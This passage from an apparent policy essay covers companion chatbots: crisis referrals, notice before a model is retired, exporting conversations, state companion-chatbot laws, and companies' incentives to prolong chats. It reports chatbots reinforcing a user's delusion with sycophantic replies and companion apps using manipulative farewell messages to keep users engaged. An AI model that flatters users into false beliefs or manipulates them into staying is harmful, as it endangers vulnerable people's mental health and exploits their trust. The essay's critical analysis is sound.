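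ChatGPT already shows local helplines in a crisis, but a suicide hotline is a poor match for someone who isn't suicidal but hasn't slept and thinks they have broken the world's encryption. That person needs a doctor soon, and perhaps later a peer group like the one Brooks helped to found. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists take a "technological history", asking patients about their chatbot use as part of an assessment. A product could let the patient export a dated record of the conversation to bring along. The patient should decide whether to share it, because they may have told the chatbot things that a doctor doesn't need to know.

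### Retiring a model or closing an account

People have also grieved over chatbots other than GPT-4o. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study of Replika users who reported intense loss and emotional harm when the company abruptly changed or ended their relationship with their companion.

Companies should give users longer notice before retiring a model. OpenAI gave two weeks before retiring GPT-4o, which is a short time for anyone who has confided in a persona every day, though nobody yet knows how much notice would be enough. The company should make the announcement in its ordinary voice, because if the persona said goodbye, a user who believed it was alive could experience a software update as a death.

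Users should also be able to export their conversations in a readable form. Steven Adler used Brooks's transcript to establish what ChatGPT had told Brooks, and a patient's transcript could help a doctor. Some users have rebuilt the persona elsewhere from such a file, but withholding the record would take away the evidence that a user needs to understand what happened or to complain about it.

Someone who thinks the company is killing a conscious being needs a reply from a person. Brooks mostly got generic answers when he wrote to OpenAI. When a company retires a model, it could give staff a script for this situation and a way to pass urgent cases to a clinician.

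Closing an account should be as easy as opening one. De Freitas and colleagues mention services that allow deletion only from a desktop computer or keep people's data indefinitely. A good closing page would ask for confirmation once, offer the export and not appeal to the user's feelings. The service could keep the data for a fixed period, in case the user wants the transcript later, and then delete it.

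### What the law requires

California and New York passed the first American laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a service must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that companies must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Each year, they must also report their number of crisis referrals to the state, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

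New York's rule covers adults too. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires that every user be told at the start of an interaction that they aren't talking to a human. This notice isn't required more than once a day, but users must be reminded at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law also requires crisis referrals, and the attorney general enforces it.

Other states followed in 2026, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven with such laws by the middle of the year, including the first two. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon, like California, require reminders only for minors. The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Both let individuals sue, and in Oregon they can claim $1,000 per violation,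 according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The privacy association IAPP reports that Washington also restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, a description that comes close to the pleading De Freitas and colleagues found.

The first two states to act then went further for children. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, which sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI supported it. In October New York banned a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for under-18s from January 1, 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The banned features include building emotional dependency, and violations carry penalties of up to $25,000 (Xinhua,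 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*). Companies will have to check users' ages, but they must offer a method that doesn't depend on government identification and delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

These laws would have done little for Brooks. The newest protections are for minors, but few of the people in Morrin and colleagues' reports were known to be under 18. Crisis protocols respond mainly to talk of self-harm, not to false beliefs. Most of the state laws also exempt products whose main purpose isn't companionship, such as productivity tools and virtual assistants, so a company could argue that they don't cover a man discussing mathematics with a general-purpose assistant. Brooks could reply that he had named the assistant Lawrence and talked to it for weeks, but he would have to win that argument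 before the laws covered him.

General consumer law may cover adults better. In December 2025, according to Au Yeung and colleagues, state attorneys general warned AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" output endangers the public. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Who gains from a longer conversation

Most of these safeguards ask a company to help customers use its product less. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. An app that shows advertisements earns more the longer customers use it. A flat subscription gives the company less reason to encourage heavy use, because a customer who chats for 14 hours a day costs more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes and pays the same. But the company still benefits from customers' attachment to the app, because it makes them more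 likely to renew.

Customers may abandon apps that use the crudest tactics. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 adults to imagine getting one of the replies to a goodbye and to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 for the companion that grabbed the user's arm, 46 for a neutral reply, and 43 for "one more thing", the line that had kept people longest. The last two averages were not significantly different. Competition alone may therefore eliminate the tactics that people notice but not the most effective one. De Freitas told Karpas that regulators might need to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

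Regulators would also need a better measure than the number of crisis referrals, which rises both when detection improves and when more users are in danger. California's new law on children's chatbot use requires independent audits, and an auditor could repeat the goodbye test on any app with a script and a few hundred farewells. This would produce a single figure that a company could improve only by letting users leave when they say goodbye.
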